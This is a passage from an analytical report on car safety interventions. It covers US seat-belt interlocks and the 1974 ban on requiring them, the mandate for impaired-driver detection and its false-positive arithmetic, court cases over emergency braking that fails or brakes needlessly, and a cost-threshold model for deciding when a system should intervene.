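Programmes for offenders will also need careful evaluation, because courts would order limiters after an unusually bad run of offences, and some of those drivers would have slowed down anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar offenders who did not get a limiter and count offences and crashes in any car they drove.

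Errors in the speed limit a car detects matter more when the driver has no override. A limiter that wrongly applies a 30 mph limit on a 70 mph road could hold the car far below the speed of the traffic behind it. The Tilburg cars had an emergency button that could deal with such a failure. An offender could use the same button as an ordinary override unless somebody checked the record of its use.

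## Seat-belt interlocks and impaired-driver detection

An interlock keeps a car from starting or going into gear until the driver meets a condition, so it can prevent a trip that a speed limiter would only slow. From August 1973 the United States required an interlock in nearly all new cars to make people wear seat belts, and Congress banned the requirement 14 months later. In 2021 Congress ordered an interlock for drivers who have drunk too much, but NHTSA has not yet written the rule requiring it.

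### How the belt interlock worked

NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit airbags or self-fastening belts, and turned to the interlock as a stopgap when those fell behind schedule. It had already tried a reminder light and buzzer. In cars from 1972, these ran for at least a minute if the driver set off with anyone in the front unbelted, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review published by the US National Academies. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or by knotting it so that it could not retract.

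The interlock allowed the engine to start only after the driver and any front passenger had sat down and then buckled up. A belt fastened before the seat sensor detected someone did not count. If someone unbuckled during the trip, a warning sounded.

This kind of seat sensor responds to weight, so it could produce a false positive by registering a heavy shopping bag as an unbelted passenger and keeping the car from starting. The interlock also stopped drivers from idling the engine or moving the car a few metres without a belt. In those cases it correctly detected an unbelted driver, but the intervention was unnecessary because the driver was in almost no danger.

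The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars without a reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, so NHTSA had some warning that owners might do this.

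### Belt use and defeat

Once the interlock was on sale, roadside observers recorded belt use in private cars. The Transportation Research Board cites a study at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) covered 19 cities for NHTSA, and the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a later survey.

| Survey | Belt use in 1973 models (buzzer) | Belt use in 1974 models (interlock) |
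|---|---|---|
| 138 sites, published 1975 | 28% | 59% |
| 19 cities, February to December 1974 | 28% | 67% |
| 19 cities, June 1975 | 20% | 43% |
| Later NHTSA survey | Not reported | 29% |

These figures count anyone wearing at least a lap belt. Use of the lap and shoulder belt together differed far more, at 64% in 1974 models and about 3% in 1973 models in February 1974. But that comparison overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new belt that combined the two parts.

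The June 1975 figures allow a rough estimate of how many people had defeated the interlock. If an intact interlock made everyone buckle up, and people in the other 1974 cars behaved like those in 1973 models, then overall use of 43% means the interlock was still effective in only about 29% of the cars. In the rest, owners had disconnected or bypassed it, or people unbuckled once the engine was running. Some of this happened after Congress had ended the requirement, but use of the combined belt in 1974 models had already fallen to 40% by December 1974, two months after the ban.

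### How Congress banned the requirement

Westefeld and Phillips report that many drivers resented the interlock because they felt it forced them to wear a belt, and some wrote to Congress. TIME's *SAFETY* reports that the House of Representatives was impressed by the "volume and vehemence" of the mail. The House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the requirement. President Ford signed the ban on the requirement in October 1974 as part of a wider road-safety act. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he presented the act as a renewal of the national commitment to highway safety.

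The act barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA then required a light and a buzzer lasting four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect. At Phoenix airport, 13.1% of people driving away in rental cars with the short reminder wore the full belt, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The limit lasted for decades. According to the Transportation Research Board, NHTSA refused a petition for stronger reminders in 1999 because it had no power to require them. Ford Motor Company voluntarily introduced a stronger reminder in its 2000 models, with an intermittent chime that lasted up to five minutes.

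State laws that fined people for not buckling up succeeded where the interlock had failed. Observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 as 42 states passed such laws. In a 1978 survey, the public had preferred automatic protection by two to one over being compelled to buckle up, whether by an interlock or a fine. The laws lasted anyway, so dislike of compulsion can't fully explain why the interlock failed. They may have lasted because police officers stop few drivers, whereas the interlock checked every driver at every start and could mistake a shopping bag for a passenger.

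A gentler interlock may work better. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a trial in which people borrowed cars for two weeks without knowing that researchers were recording their belt use. In the second week, half of them had a car that would not shift into gear until they buckled up, though they could still idle the engine. The share of travel time they spent belted rose from 85% to 89%, while it fell from 77% to 69% among those who had only a reminder. Most of the 12-point difference came from the decline in the reminder group. People also have little reason to disable a lock in a car they must return, as NHTSA's rental-car study had found about 45 years earlier.

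### Detecting a drunk driver

The 2021 infrastructure law that led to the AEB standard also requires NHTSA to mandate impaired-driver detection technology in new passenger vehicles. The technology must "prevent or limit" driving if it detects impairment, or a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in most states. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above that level, about 30% of all road deaths.

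Detection must also be passive. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the rulemaking, interprets this to mean that the system must work without the car's occupants doing anything, so a tube that the driver must blow into would not qualify.

One approach is to measure alcohol in the driver's normal breathing. A research programme that NHTSA and an industry coalition began in 2008 is developing a sensor to do this as the driver gets in. Mouthwash, vaping or alcohol spilled on clothing could cause false positives, and the size of the cabin may affect the reading. Passive detection spares sober drivers the daily chore of blowing directly at a sensor, but it makes the measurement harder because the breath sample is much less clean.

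The same programme is working on a touch sensor for the start button or the rim of the steering wheel. The sensor shines light into the skin and estimates the alcohol level from how much light the tissue absorbs at chosen wavelengths. Gloves could interfere with it, and a sober passenger could press the button for a drunk driver unless a camera checked whose finger it was.

Cameras can also detect signs of impairment itself, such as drooping eyelids and changes in gaze or pupil size. Software can combine these signs with weaving or uneven speed. But tired drivers show many of the same signs, and they may need only a warning and a break, whereas a drunk driver needs hours to recover. Lane centring could hide the weaving by steering for the driver. Detection also takes time, so it would usually come after the car had set off. If the car then stopped in its lane, another vehicle could hit it.

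NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a December report to Congress, describes a review of 331 technologies, which found none on the market that could identify alcohol impairment while someone was driving. The agency's next report, also titled *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), found no material change by February 2026. Several states were testing sensors that need a directed breath, but no production car could passively measure a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08.

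### Five years without a rule

The law required a final rule by 15 November 2024 but allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA missed the first deadline. In September 2025, *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (Dingell and Lujan, 2025) pressed the agency on behalf of the mandate's supporters in Congress. NHTSA's February 2026 report gave no date even for a proposed rule. In October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column, noted that the agency had still issued no regulations.

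Opponents want Congress to repeal the mandate. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reported in July that Representative Scott Perry was promoting the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost. Social media posts had claimed that kill switches would arrive in 2027, but carmakers have no standard to comply with, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejected the claim.

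The belt interlock still affects what NHTSA can require. A safety standard must be practicable, and in 1979 a federal appeals court wrote that it would be hard to call a system practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". Federal law forbids carmakers, dealers and repair shops to disable required safety equipment, but it doesn't forbid owners to do so. If enough owners disconnected an alcohol sensor, the standard requiring it would lose much of its benefit and perhaps its legal basis.

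Surveys suggest more public support for impaired-driver detection than there was for seat-belt interlocks in 1974. NHTSA's January 2024 notice cites one in which 63.4% of respondents supported the mandate and 64.9% agreed that all new cars should have a sensor to stop people over the limit from driving. But that statement didn't mention that a real sensor would also stop some sober drivers.

### Screening 227 billion trips

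NHTSA's 2026 report uses an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. If a detector were 99.9% accurate and wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in every 1,000, it would do so about 227 million times a year, or 622,000 times a day. The report gives a figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at that accuracy, which is too low for its own number of trips. Even at 99.99% accuracy, there would be about 23 million errors a year.

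The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers would stop nearly all of these trips, but also 227 million sober ones. About 64% of the drivers it stopped would be sober, because drunk trips are rarer than the detector's errors, which occur on one trip in 1,000. The estimate depends on what people admit in surveys, so the true number of drunk trips may be higher. If it were five times as high, about a quarter of the stopped drivers would still be sober.

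The error rate looks less alarming for a single car. The roughly 280 million cars and light trucks on American roads each make about 800 trips a year, so at that rate a sober driver would be wrongly kept from starting the car about once every 15 months. The Cadillacs in Flannagan and colleagues' study braked automatically about that often. But that braking usually lasted a fraction of a second, while a car that won't start can make someone miss a shift at work or a flight.

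On cost alone, even this error rate might be acceptable. NHTSA values the deaths caused by alcohol-impaired driving in 2023 at about $165 billion. If the detector prevented all of them, wrong stops would cancel the benefit only if they cost more than about $730 each on average. If it prevented half, that threshold would be about $360. NHTSA calls the current error rate at blood-alcohol levels near the legal limit "unacceptably high", but it has not decided what accuracy it would accept. It also knows of no technology whose developers claim close to 99.9% accuracy.

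The average also doesn't show which drivers the errors would affect. A nurse who uses alcohol hand gel all day might be unable to start the car after every shift, while most drivers never have a problem. NHTSA has asked whether a camera might misjudge older drivers or people with facial differences or chronic illnesses. Drivers whom the system often misjudged would have the strongest reason to disconnect it.

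Allowing a second test would help if the cause of the error fades, as it does with mouthwash. If errors were independent, it would reduce wrong stops from one in 1,000 trips to one in a million, or about 227,000 a year. It would do little for a driver whose face or skin causes a false reading every time.

NHTSA has also suggested starting with a blood alcohol limit of 0.15. With a limit of 0.08, a small measurement error can make a driver who is legally fit to drive appear to be over it, whereas a limit of 0.15 leaves a wide margin. Nearly two thirds of alcohol-impaired deaths involve levels of at least 0.15, so the higher limit would still address about 8,000 deaths a year. However, it would prevent far fewer drunk-driving trips than a limit of 0.08, and drivers at 0.10 might assume they were safe to drive because the car started.

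Stopping a driver can do harm even when the car has correctly detected impairment. In its notice, NHTSA gives the example of a camper who has been drinking and needs to escape a wildfire. The agency asks whether cars should have an emergency override, perhaps with a limited top speed, and how to keep drunk drivers from using it routinely.

### Interlocks ordered by courts

American drivers convicted of drink-driving may already face a stricter lock. A court or licensing authority may require an alcohol interlock, which the driver must blow into before the car will start. These interlocks usually lock at a blood alcohol level well below 0.08. NHTSA supports state laws that require them and describes them as proven to prevent impaired driving among convicted drivers. They have not provoked a public backlash like the one against seat-belt interlocks in 1974.

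An alcohol interlock is much more likely to be right when it blocks a convicted drunk driver than when it blocks a driver from the general population. Suppose a convicted driver would be over the limit on one start in 50, and the device is wrong once in 1,000. It would then block about 20 starts correctly for every one it blocked wrongly. Across the whole population, wrong blocks would outnumber correct ones. A conviction also gives the authorities a reason to restrict that driver, while someone who has never driven drunk can fairly ask what justifies a test at every start.

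Offenders also consent, in a limited sense, when they accept the device to keep driving. If every new car had a lock, buyers could avoid it only by choosing an older car. Offenders can also be penalized for removing an interlock, because it is a legal condition, while federal law would let other owners disconnect theirs.

At the same error rate and about 800 starts a year, a sober offender would be wrongly stopped every 15 months, as often as any other driver with the device. But if only 300,000 offenders had it, there would be about 240,000 wrong stops a year instead of 227 million, and Congress would have little sympathy for most of the people affected. However, a court can order the lock only after a conviction, so limiting it to offenders would not prevent a crash on a driver's first drunk trip.

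## Liability for braking wrongly, failing to brake and switching off

A safety system can contribute to a crash by braking when it shouldn't or by failing to brake when it should. Courts may then have to divide liability between the driver and the carmaker. Most of the American decisions concern vehicles that had no such system or whose system did not act. Owners have also sued over cars that braked for no reason, but mainly to recover money they had spent on the car.

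### Cars that brake for nothing

If a car brakes when the road ahead is clear and is hit from behind, the following driver usually takes most of the blame, because drivers must leave enough room to stop. That driver's insurer may therefore pay for a crash caused by a sensor error. To recover money from the carmaker, the insurer or an injured person would have to prove that the car braked without cause because of a defect. No published American decision appears to have held a carmaker liable for such a collision.

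The main suits over false braking are class actions, in which a few owners sue on behalf of many. Honda and Nissan owners argued that they had paid for a system that didn't work properly, so they could sue without having crashed.

The Honda suit began in 2018 and reached a jury in March 2026. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, it originally covered lane keeping and cruise control too, but by the trial only automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the 2017–2019 CR-V and 2018–2020 Accord remained. Honda told the jury that no system can be perfect, that an imperfect one still prevents collisions, and that the owner's manuals list the system's limitations.

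A jury rejected contract claims against Honda by owners in California and New York but could not agree on a claim under California's consumer protection law, according to the Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

Some owners said they had stopped driving their cars because of the braking, although they could have switched the system off with a button. The button may have made their loss look smaller, but using it would have removed the protection they had paid for. FMVSS 127, the American AEB standard, prohibits off switches, so carmakers will not be able to cite such a button in cases about cars that must meet the standard.

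The Nissan owners' claim that their cars were defective has not gone to trial. In March 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let owners in ten states sue as groups. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in November 2024 because the judge had not examined the issues rigorously enough, according to Faegre Drinker (2024), which represented Nissan. The case went back to the trial judge, who could consider new evidence for allowing the group claims (Insurance Journal, 2024).

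The dispute was partly about whether the owners' cars all had the same defect. An expert for Nissan testified that rates of brake-related warranty claims varied widely between models and software updates, according to *Appeals court finds a district court shouldn't have certified an automatic emergency braking lawsuit*. What Nissan knew about the braking when each owner bought their car also varied with the purchase date. Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit* adds that a group claim can fail if each buyer must show they relied on what the company told them or left out.

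Each software update may reduce false braking, but it also splits the owners into more groups with different software, which makes it harder for them to sue together. Few would sue alone over a fault that had cost them only part of the car's value.

### Vehicles without AEB

According to IADC's *Driver Assistance Safety Technology*, lawyers who defend truck makers distinguish "failure to equip" cases, where the vehicle lacked the system, from "failure to perform" cases, where the vehicle had the system but it did not work as it should.

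The leading failure-to-equip case on AEB began in 2015, when a Jeep Grand Cherokee hit Melissa Varela's stopped car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. The Jeep did not have AEB, which was standard on the two most expensive versions of the model and optional on this one. Varela sued the maker, FCA.

FCA argued that federal policy barred the suit. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the duties that state courts impose when they award damages. NHTSA had no AEB standard at the time, so FCA relied on the agency's guidance and its 2017 refusal to start writing one. FCA read these as a decision to leave the choice to carmakers.

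The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Montgomery's opinion in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022) distinguished the case from *Geier v. American Honda*, in which the US Supreme Court had barred a suit over a missing airbag. In *Geier*, the government had deliberately let carmakers choose between restraints because it wanted a mix of them on the road. NHTSA, by contrast, refused to write an AEB rule because it expected the carmakers' voluntary commitment and safety ratings to bring similar benefits, and because it thought a rule could delay standard AEB by three years or more. A verdict for Varela might even have helped NHTSA by pushing carmakers to fit AEB sooner.

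The ruling removed one defence but did not decide whether the Jeep was defective. A federal standard will not necessarily end such suits, because a company that complies with a safety standard can still be liable under state law (statute reproduced in Duke University, 2021). However, the standard could bar a claim that contradicts it. For example, someone injured by false braking in a car covered by FMVSS 127 would struggle to argue that the maker should have fitted an off switch.

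Later federal cases have focused more on what carmakers owe their customers than on national policy. In *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023), in federal district court in Arizona, the widow of a tow-truck driver who had crashed while apparently fighting fatigue sued over missing lane-keeping and drowsiness systems. FCA argued that it had no duty to install premium safety features. The judge said FCA had a general duty to make a reasonably safe vehicle, and a jury could decide whether it had done so. Land Line's *Trucking companies sued for not including nonmandatory safety systems* reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss a suit over a truck without collision warning or automatic braking.

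*Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC*, a 2025 California Court of Appeal decision, shows why a driver's carelessness does not automatically clear the manufacturer of liability. A Freightliner Cascadia travelling at over 55 mph hit Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light, killing her and her passenger. Daimler had already announced that its Detroit Assurance 4.0 braking system would be standard, but buyers could still decline it, and the dealer had ordered this truck without it. One witness put the system's price at a little over $2,000.

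The trial court had ruled for Daimler because an attentive driver could have stopped. The appeals court answered that a death can have more than one legal cause. Some truck drivers will predictably fail to brake, and Daimler had designed the system for that situation. The court also held that manufacturers must take reasonable care when deciding whether to fit such a system, which does not require them to fit it every time.

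Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether the truck was defective or examine the conditions in which the system might have failed to stop it. Those conditions could be decisive in other cases, since even good systems prevent only some crashes.

Courts have been less receptive to claims about missing lane systems. In *Berkoski v. Honda*, a New Jersey appeals court found that a 2016 CR-V without such a system was reasonably safe as a matter of law. Franklin & Prokopik's *New Theories of Liability Against Vehicle Manufacturers Based on Advanced Safety Features* (2026) notes that the court also found gaps in the evidence that one would have prevented the crash.

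The Arizona Supreme Court followed that decision in July 2026 in *Maywald v. Toyota* (Beene, 2026). The driver of a 2019 Toyota 4Runner had fallen asleep and hit Shawn and Tanya Maywald's vehicle head-on, and the couple argued that the 4Runner should have had lane departure warning (LDW). The court held that a plaintiff must first prove a defect and then that it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A vehicle that an awake driver can keep in its lane is not defective merely because it lacks LDW. The court feared that the opposite rule would make carmakers liable for omitting any feasible safety feature.

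*Maywald* could also hurt claims about missing AEB, although the evidence that AEB prevents crashes is much stronger than the evidence for LDW. The court relied on the driver's duty to control the vehicle, which includes braking. It also disapproved two earlier state decisions that the federal judge had cited in *Michael*. Arizona has removed the federal obstacle to a claim like Varela's but made the claim harder to win.

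### Systems that fail to act

The Ninth Circuit's *Jauregui v. PACCAR, Inc* (2026) is a failure-to-perform case that includes a challenge to a system's limit for false braking. Jose Jauregui Soto died when his truck hit another that had stalled in the middle of a highway. His widow, Sandra Jauregui, argued that his truck's Bendix system should have warned him and braked.

She lost because she could not prove a defect. Her expert blamed the algorithm without having read its code, reasoning that it must be faulty because the system had not acted. She also could not show that buyers expected the system to work every time, because the manual warned that on rare occasions it might not detect a vehicle in the lane ahead.

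She also argued that the design itself was defective because it allowed no more than one false alert per 1,000 miles and one false braking event per 5,000 miles. A strict limit on false braking does lead to more missed hazards, so her reasoning is sound in principle. But the court found that she had not explained why these limits were unreasonable, shown that they departed from industry practice, or identified a better alternative.

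Bendix's limit on false braking does not look strict. The trucks that Grove and colleagues studied braked falsely about once every 350,000 miles, or about once every 18,500 miles if unnecessary braking is included. Unless Bendix counted false braking very differently, its limit allowed a more sensitive setting than those trucks had. Jauregui would have needed to show how many more stalled trucks such a setting would detect and how much more false braking it would cause. Usually only manufacturers have that data, so her lawyers would have had to obtain it from Bendix during the case.

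Part of the decision could help drivers whose cars brake for no reason. The court accepted that an unexplained failure can be evidence of a defect in a new or lightly used product, such as a boat that broke apart after about ten hours of use. This rule did not help Jauregui, because the stalled truck had covered about 121,000 miles. The rule would fit the San Francisco couple's account of a ten-day-old Honda much better, but the court was applying Arizona law and its decision is not a binding precedent.

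### Drivers who switch off or override a system

No published decision appears to settle how much blame a driver bears for switching off AEB or for overriding a correct intervention. If a driver who has switched AEB off hits another car, the victim has little need to raise that fact, because the driver is already at fault for not braking. Switching AEB off matters more when the driver sues the carmaker, or when the driver and carmaker dispute their shares of the blame.

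Most American states reduce a person's compensation by their share of the fault. In California and Arizona, a driver with losses of $1 million who was 70% to blame would recover $300,000. In many other states, a driver who was mostly to blame would recover nothing.

Courts have more experience with drivers who did not wear a seat belt. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal set the usual reduction in damages at 25% for injuries that a belt would have prevented and 15% for injuries that it would have made less severe. British law did not yet require drivers to wear belts. By analogy, a driver could be partly to blame for switching AEB off even where the law allows it. But AEB prevents only about half of the crashes it is meant for, so a court would first have to decide whether it would have prevented the crash in question.

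The driver's reason for switching AEB off should matter too. An owner who did so because it kept braking unnecessarily could argue that the carmaker's defect led to the crash. *Ortiz* gives that argument some support, since a manufacturer can remain liable when the driver's conduct was foreseeable, and carmakers know that some drivers switch systems off. However, no court appears to have ruled on this argument.

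The case closest to an override is *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which kept the cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* reports that the judge largely rejected this argument before the trial. The judge held that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for.

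In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict is only a rough guide to other overrides, because the driver had not decided to cancel the braking.

Electronic records can help establish what happened. Wiacek and colleagues could tell from Honda crash recorders whether lane keeping and AEB were on. In the United States this data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, but a court can order its release. Under stricter EU rules, authorities can get data from the required recorders only for accident research and analysis.

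A record of an override is still easy to misread. If courts treated every override as deliberate, they would blame some drivers for resisting the car's steering by reflex or for pressing the wrong pedal.

It is also unclear whether an insurer can refuse an ordinary claim only because the driver had switched AEB off. No court appears to have allowed this.

### Software and updates in British and EU law

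In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate people injured in an accident that the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. An injured person therefore does not have to prove a software defect before being paid, and an insurer is better able to pursue a manufacturer than an individual is.

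The Act also lets a policy exclude the insured person's own injuries if the accident happened because they altered the software against the policy's terms or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims but can reclaim the money from the insured person if the policy allows it.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving cars and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Neither Act's special rules cover AEB or lane keeping in a car that a person is driving. Those cases fall under ordinary negligence law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which generally judges a product's safety by what people could expect when the maker supplied it.

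The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers ordinary driver assistance. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road stay under the older rules. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

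Manufacturers also remain responsible for software after the sale, as long as they control it. If an update makes a car brake for shadows, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the car was not defective when it left the factory. The same applies if the manufacturer fails to supply an update that the car needs to remain safe. An owner who neglects to install an available update may receive less compensation. A better version released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

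Under another provision, a court deciding whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. This could help someone injured when AEB missed a hazard, although people are not necessarily entitled to expect AEB to prevent every crash.

The directive would also have eased some of Jauregui's difficulties. A European court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. But the directive covers injury and damage to other property, not the reduced value of the car itself, so claims like those of the Honda and Nissan owners would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

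### Which mistake costs the manufacturer more

Liability can affect the intervention threshold a manufacturer chooses, depending on how much it pays for false braking and for crashes the system fails to prevent. Suppose a crash that AEB should have prevented costs $200,000 and a false braking event costs $20 on average, since most are harmless. The crash costs 10,000 times as much, and that ratio stays the same if the manufacturer pays a tenth of both costs. If it pays half the cost of false braking but only 5% of the cost of missed crashes, the ratio falls to 1,000. The manufacturer would then have a financial reason to set the threshold too high, so that the car brakes too rarely.

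The law does seem to favour inaction. When a car fails to brake, the driver has usually failed to brake too and takes much of the blame, as in *Benavides*, whereas the driver of a car that brakes for no reason may have done nothing wrong. *Maywald* goes further by protecting carmakers in Arizona cases from claims that they left out a lane system, but not from claims about how a system they fitted works.

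Carmakers reply that liability for missing systems would also discourage safety features. After *Varela*, FCA warned that such suits could hold back new technology (Insurance Journal, *Arizona High Court Rules Jeep Can Be Sued Over Girl’s Death*, 2022). The National Association of Manufacturers (2025) told the California Supreme Court that companies might sell only expensive versions with every feature, or stop innovating altogether. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, also asked that court to review *Ortiz*, arguing that making a product safer in one respect can make it less safe in others.

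The warning is somewhat convincing for new and unproven equipment, but less so for a braking system that Daimler had called life-saving and was about to make standard. Under a duty of reasonable care, a company can also defend leaving out a feature that is expensive or unreliable.

However, false braking has so far cost manufacturers little in court. Most false braking injures nobody, the following driver usually takes the blame for a collision, and the Honda and Nissan owners have struggled to prove a shared defect. A failure to brake can kill someone, which gives the family a reason to sue and a jury a reason to award large damages. On this view, manufacturers face more liability when their cars brake too rarely than when they brake too often, and other drivers and their insurers bear some of the cost of unnecessary braking.

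The second argument fits the court results better, at least for AEB. But false braking can also lead to recalls and lost customers, which may matter more than damages when engineers set a threshold. Daimler faces pressure from both directions. In *Ortiz* it is defending a truck that lacked Detroit Assurance, while NHTSA is investigating false braking in trucks that have it.

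## Calculating when to intervene

Liability can push a carmaker's intervention threshold up or down. Judging whether it is too high or too low requires comparing it with a threshold based on everyone's losses, regardless of who pays for them. That second threshold depends on the probability of harm, the losses a correct intervention prevents and the losses a wrong one causes.

### The cost threshold

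Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the car does nothing. Let *B* be what an intervention saves if harm would have followed, and *C* what it costs if not. On average, intervening gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At exactly that probability, 20 of every 21 interventions would be wrong, but the benefit of the one correct intervention would offset their combined harm.

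Doctors have long had the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied the rule to software that read a user's email and could open the calendar unasked. In both versions, *B* is the difference in outcome between acting and not acting when action is needed. If braking turns a serious crash into a minor one, *B* is the harm of the serious crash minus the harm of the minor one.

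| *B* relative to *C* | Intervention threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

The last two rows match the earlier liability example. The best threshold for everyone would be 0.01%, but a manufacturer that paid a larger share of the cost of false braking than of missed crashes would prefer 0.1%, ten times too high.

*p* is the probability of a crash, not of an obstacle. It may be certain that a stopped delivery van is ahead, but if 19 of 20 drivers would steer around it, *p* is only 5%. That is just enough to justify braking when *B* is 20 times *C*. An engineer who also cut *B* to a twentieth, because most drivers would have avoided the van, would be counting the drivers' skill twice. The threshold would rise to 50% and the car would not brake. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar double counting in medicine, where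 doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent.

The harm from a wrong intervention (*C*) also depends on the situation. In Horvitz's software, an unwanted calendar was more disruptive when the user was concentrating on something else. In a car, needless braking is more dangerous with a truck close behind. If the truck makes *C* four times as large, the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 17%.

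*Vision Zero* (2019) argues that engineers accept more missed hazards from automatic emergency braking to keep false positives extremely rare, because sudden braking is dangerous. A system that braked gradually could use a lower threshold for intervening, but it would have to start earlier, when the car has less information about what the driver will do. The resulting unnecessary interventions would offset some of the benefit.

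Leaving out part of *C* makes a car brake too readily. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency brake for a simulated self-driving competition. Its first settings triggered braking at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs without a collision, mostly because of cars parked at the kerb. The developers changed the settings, but the competition's scoring still rewarded cautious braking because it did not penalise a car for being hit from behind.

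The car can also warn the driver instead of braking or doing nothing. Horvitz's software had a similar option. It could ask the user a question, which was less useful than a correct action but less annoying than a wrong one. Suppose that braking has a benefit of 20 if the hazard is real and a harm of 1 if it isn't, while a warning has a benefit of 12 and a harm of 0.1. The car should warn when *p* is above 0.8%, but brake only when *p* is above about 10%, because braking has to be better than a warning, not just better than doing nothing. In a simulator experiment in Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (2007), drivers who got an early warning before the urgent one, with a display of where the hazard was, avoided hazards more effectively than drivers without early warnings.

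### When emergencies are rare

Even a very accurate system will often be wrong when it intervenes, because emergencies are rare. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 is a true emergency, that the system catches 95% of emergencies, and that it intervenes wrongly once in 100,000 safe moments. Ten million decisions would include 100 emergencies. The system would catch 95 of them and intervene wrongly about 100 times, so about 49% of its interventions would be correct. If it intervened wrongly ten times as often, that share would fall to about 9%.

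*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described this problem before most cars had such systems. By the same arithmetic, most drivers stopped by a 99.9% accurate alcohol detector could be sober.

Simulations can hide how often a system would brake unnecessarily, because they contain far more emergencies than real driving does. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* tested a method that waits for several consecutive urgent sensor scans before braking. In a simulation of crossing traffic, the method braked in 76% of 34,663 avoidable collisions and 1.1% of 71,497 safe crossings, so about 97% of its interventions were correct. With the same error rates but only one emergency in 100,000 decisions, about one intervention in 1,500 would be correct. The real figure should be better,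 because ordinary driving is easier to recognise as safe than a simulated near miss. A second simulation, in which the vehicle ahead braked, had only 18 safe cases, far too few to measure false braking.

An accuracy of 49% is easily good enough if *B* is 20 times *C*. The 95 correct interventions bring a benefit of 1,900 times *C*, and the 100 wrong ones do harm of 100 times *C*. But 49% is an average, and the threshold applies to each intervention separately. Suppose engineers make the system more sensitive, so that it catches two more emergencies and intervenes wrongly 50 more times. About 39% of all interventions would still be correct, well above the 4.8% threshold. But only 3.8% of the 52 additional interventions would be correct, so the change would do more harm than good.

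### Sensitivity and use

A system prevents nothing while it is off. If it catches 90% of hazards but is on in only 51% of cars, it protects against 46% of hazards across all cars. One that catches 70% and is on in 87% of cars protects against 61%. This example uses invented detection rates and activation rates from the 2016 and 2023 observations of lane systems. Those observations don't suggest that use rose because the systems became less sensitive.

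Reducing detection from 90% to 70% would protect against more hazards only if it raised use from 51% to at least 66%. The calculation also assumes that drivers who switch the system off face as many hazards as the rest. In the General Motors records, however, drivers who had lane warnings off triggered more of them, which suggests that they face more hazards. If they faced twice as many, the more sensitive system would protect against 31% of all hazards and the less sensitive one against 54%.

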